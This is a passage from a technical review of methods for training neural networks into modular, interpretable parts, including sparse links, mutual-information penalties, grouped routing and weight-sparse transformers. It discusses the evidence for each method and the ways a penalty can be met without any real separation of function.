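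This task has an obvious modular solution. Each group recognises its own digit and tells the other only whether it is odd or even, which takes a single bit. The researchers varied the number of links in each direction from one to all 10,000, and measured specialisation in three ways:

- They froze the network, retrained only the last step of one group's output, and compared how well it could name its own digit and the other group's digit. The output passed through just five units, so that the retrained step could not simply work out the answer from a copy of the image.
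- They trained a mask to keep the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit, and counted how many of these were in each group.
- They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a group's activity stayed.

Each measure gives one score for a group's own digit and one for the other digit. Specialisation is the first score minus the second, divided by their sum. If a group correctly identifies its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 10% of the time, its specialisation is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it identifies both equally well, its specialisation is 0.

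On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible links existed, which corresponds to a modularity score *Q* above 0.49 (the maximum is 0.5). On the mask measure, it rose gradually from the start, but only slightly until *Q* passed about 0.4. A network with a *Q* of 0.35, which most people would call modular, could have almost no specialisation.

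This is probably because limiting the number of links doesn't limit what they carry. Ten links are enough to send the identity of a digit, one for each possibility, and 1% of the possible links is a hundred. The task needs only one bit, but the loss doesn't penalise sending more. Parnas's interfaces instead restrict what information about each module is available to the others.

The published version adds that specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and that it was more likely when the network had few resources. Hidden cues such as the hangar don't meet the first condition, because the hangar and the runway always appear together in the training images. Béna and Goodman also found that specialisation changes over time as information moves between groups, so a group that handles one digit early in a calculation may handle both later.

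### Penalising shared information

If the number of links is the wrong thing to limit, a designer could limit the information that groups share. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For example, the mutual information between two groups is one bit if they always hold the same random bit and zero if they hold independent bits.

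Mutual information between large groups of units is hard to calculate, so the researchers trained a second network to estimate it. This estimator sees pairs of activity patterns, one from each half of the main network. Some pairs come from the same moment and others are shuffled, and the better it can tell them apart, the more information the halves must share. The estimator takes 20 training steps for every step of the main network, which minimises

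task loss + λ₁ × (sum of squared weights) / 2 + λ₂ × estimated mutual information

In one task, the network had to remember two bits that could each change without affecting the other. All 20 networks trained with the information penalty and all 20 trained without it succeeded, so the penalty did not visibly hurt performance on this simple task. Networks trained with the penalty averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0, where both halves of the network follow the two outputs equally, to 1, where each half follows only one output. Networks trained without it averaged 0.07.

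The weights separated much less than the activity did. Average *Q* was 0.30 when calculated from correlations between units, but 0.11 when calculated from the weights. Activity also separated earlier in training than the weights did. In a second task, networks had to separate two mixed chaotic signals. Removing the penalty on squared weights left the *Q* for activity at 0.38 but reduced the *Q* for weights from 0.09 to 0.01, so an analyst looking only at the weights of those networks would have found almost no sign of two groups.

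The averages obscure an important failure, since the weights had no clear modular structure in 10 of the 20 memory networks. In the example that Tomoda and colleagues examined, one half did both jobs while the other produced mostly noise. Two groups share little information if one carries none, so this outcome satisfies the penalty as well as splitting the jobs between them does. The researchers still describe these runs as functionally specialised, which doesn't fit their own example. They also relied on correlations and weights, and didn't disable either half to see which memory disappeared.

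### Sending each input to one group

Mixture-of-experts models contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses only some of them to process each input. Engineers use this design mainly to add capacity without adding computation for every input. Experts are easy to identify because the designers set their boundaries, but an expert may not have a function that a person can name.

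SCM works like a mixture of experts without a router. It divides a layer into groups and keeps only the group with the strongest total response to an image. One extra term in the loss rewards a clear winner for each image, and a second rewards using all the groups equally often across a batch. Without the second term, a group that started slightly ahead would be selected for more images, learn from them, and be selected even more often, until the other groups were useless.

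Neither term uses the class labels, but Rossigneux and Haroun found that related classes went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance, and that some groups responded mainly to dogs or to vehicles. They also compared SCM with a learned router that chose among the same groups. The table gives the mutual information between an image's class and its group, as a percentage of the maximum for that number of groups. An ordinary version of the network was about 59% accurate.

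| Number of groups | Accuracy, learned router | Accuracy, SCM | Class information, learned router | Class information, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.6% | 57.9% | 36% | 46% |
| 8 | 55.5% | 57.8% | 38% | 43% |
| 16 | 51.0% | 56.8% | 33% | 47% |

The learned router became much less accurate as the number of groups increased. This result may not apply to large mixture-of-experts models, because engineers normally add experts to make a model larger. The experiment instead divided a layer of fixed size, so about 32 of its 512 units were active when there were 16 groups.

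Class information was below half of the maximum, so "the dog group" is only an approximate label. Other groups handle many of the dogs, and the dog group also handles other things. SCM did better in two stronger image networks, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, where class information was 77% and 81% of the maximum and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original.

The requirement to use all groups equally can also make the groups harder to name. If 70% of the images show animals and there are four groups, animals have to fill nearly three of them, even if a single animal group would be more natural. The groups also vary between training runs. Of the pairs of classes that shared a group in a network with four groups, 28% also shared one in a separately trained network with eight. Random assignment would give 14%, and splitting each of the four groups in half would give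 about 48%. An inspector's labels for the groups in one network would therefore be a poor guide to those in another.

As a control, Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the groups active during training. The groups still developed recognisable preferences for certain classes, but they relied on one another, and accuracy fell when only the preferred group stayed active. Knowing which images a group responds to is therefore not enough to know what it can do alone. Training with one active group removes this reliance within a layer, because the other groups output zero. But the groups still compete to be active, so an inspector can't predict whether the dog group will process an image without knowing how strongly the other three respond to it.

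These are all image classifiers, and Rossigneux and Haroun leave language models to future work. Naming experts is likely to be harder in language models, because the router usually chooses experts separately for each token in each layer that has them. An expert could specialise in commas or the endings of long words rather than in a subject such as chemistry.

Designers can avoid guessing what each expert does by deciding its purpose in advance. In gradient routing, which *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity* describes as related work, they specify which part of the network learns from which data. This lets a user remove a particular ability later. It also comes closer to requirements traceability than anything else here, because designers record the purposes before training starts. The record covers only the purposes they listed, and they still need to test whether each part does only its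 assigned job.

### Removing most of the weights

OpenAI's researchers trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, without defining groups of units (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each unit then has only a few connections, so an analyst can trace what affects it.

To measure the benefit, the researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with similar losses on ordinary text. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned both models to the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. At that ratio, a dense circuit with 1,600 connections would correspond to a sparse one with 100, which is few enough to draw by hand. The researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections.

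They also removed the circuits and left everything else in place, which severely impaired performance on the tasks. A circuit that is both sufficient and necessary is much better evidence than one that is only sufficient. To show that the circuit is a separate module, they would also need to show that other abilities survive its removal. Small circuits can leave out whatever suppresses wrong answers, as the six pieces behind "her" did in Bushnaq and colleagues' model.

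Sparsity reduces a model's capability, but the sixteenfold figure doesn't measure that reduction. It compares two models matched on loss, so it leaves out whatever extra size or training the sparse model needed to reach the same loss. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), describes the sparse models as keeping "some language modeling capability", which suggests that the reduction is considerable.

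The follow-up tests whether people can interpret single weights. It compares sparse models with dense ones, including Pythia-70m, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models are interpretable, far more than in the dense models. This is notable because a weight in an ordinary network has no purpose that an engineer could record. The share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is a better measure than the share of all weights, because the paper counts zeros as trivially interpretable. If 99% of a model's weights were zero, it would score 99% even if nobody could explain any of the others.

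A network can be sparse without being modular. Suppose each of 1,000 units is linked to three others chosen at random. From any unit, three others are one step away, up to six more are two steps away, and the number can double with each step, so most of the network is within about ten steps. Every unit is easy to describe, but the network has no groups with weak links between them. Sparsity gives an inspector fewer interactions to follow, but the inspector can't assume that any region can be studied alone.

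Since companies deploy dense models, the researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one. Linear maps called bridges convert each model's activations into the other's at each stage, and the sparse model is trained so that mixtures of sparse and dense layers predict text well. An analyst could then look for a circuit in the sparse model and test the matching activity in the dense one. As with transcoders, good predictions from the substitute don't prove that the original computes them in the same way.

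### Meeting the target without separating the functions

Gradient descent may satisfy a penalty meant to produce modules without separating functions, if that is an easier way to reduce the loss. For example, it can silence half of the network, and other such solutions are harder to notice.

Small weights between groups can add up even when the score *C* is close to 1. Suppose a layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs in four equal groups, with weights of 1 inside groups and 0.058 between them. Its *C* is 0.99, because squaring the weights makes the small ones count for very little. But each output unit receives 16 inputs from its own group and 48 from the others. If all the inputs are equally active, the outside ones contribute 48 × 0.058 = 2.8, compared with 16 from inside. That additional 17% or so could easily push a unit across a threshold.

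Rescaling ReLU units can also improve a network's score without changing its outputs. In a network with three equally strong layers of weights, for example, multiplying the first and third by 10 and dividing the second by 100 makes the middle layer a thousand times weaker than the other two. The n-cut for dividing the network into an early half and a late half then falls from 0.67 to about 0.001. This change would lower a penalty calculated from raw weights, so engineers need to put the weights into a standard form before calculating it.

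Interactions can move to parts of the network that the penalty doesn't cover. In Golechha and colleagues' image network, the penalty doesn't apply to the layers on either side of the separated layer. All four groups in the separated layer receive features from the same earlier layers, and the final layer combines their outputs. A later layer can therefore respond to a pattern spread across all four groups, even if no weight connects them directly.

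A penalty on mutual information has a different weakness, which is that it can be zero even when a later layer needs both groups to recover one memory. Suppose a network must remember two independent random bits, *a* and *b*. One group stores *b*, and the other stores whether *a* and *b* differ. Knowing either group's contents gives no information about the other's, so their mutual information is zero. But a later layer needs both groups to recover *a*, so removing the group that stores *b* destroys both memories. If mutual information is estimated, training also favours any useful shared information that the estimator fails to detect, because the main network isn't penalised for it.

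An ablation would expose the dependence between the two memory groups and would also have exposed the silent half in Tomoda and colleagues' example. Ablations are most informative when the network has not been trained to pass them, because a network trained to pass one set of removals may still fail another, as the longer searches for damaging removals showed in Bushnaq and colleagues' model. Engineers who train for modularity therefore need to hold back some tests, as they do with test images, and run the same tests on a network trained without the penalty.
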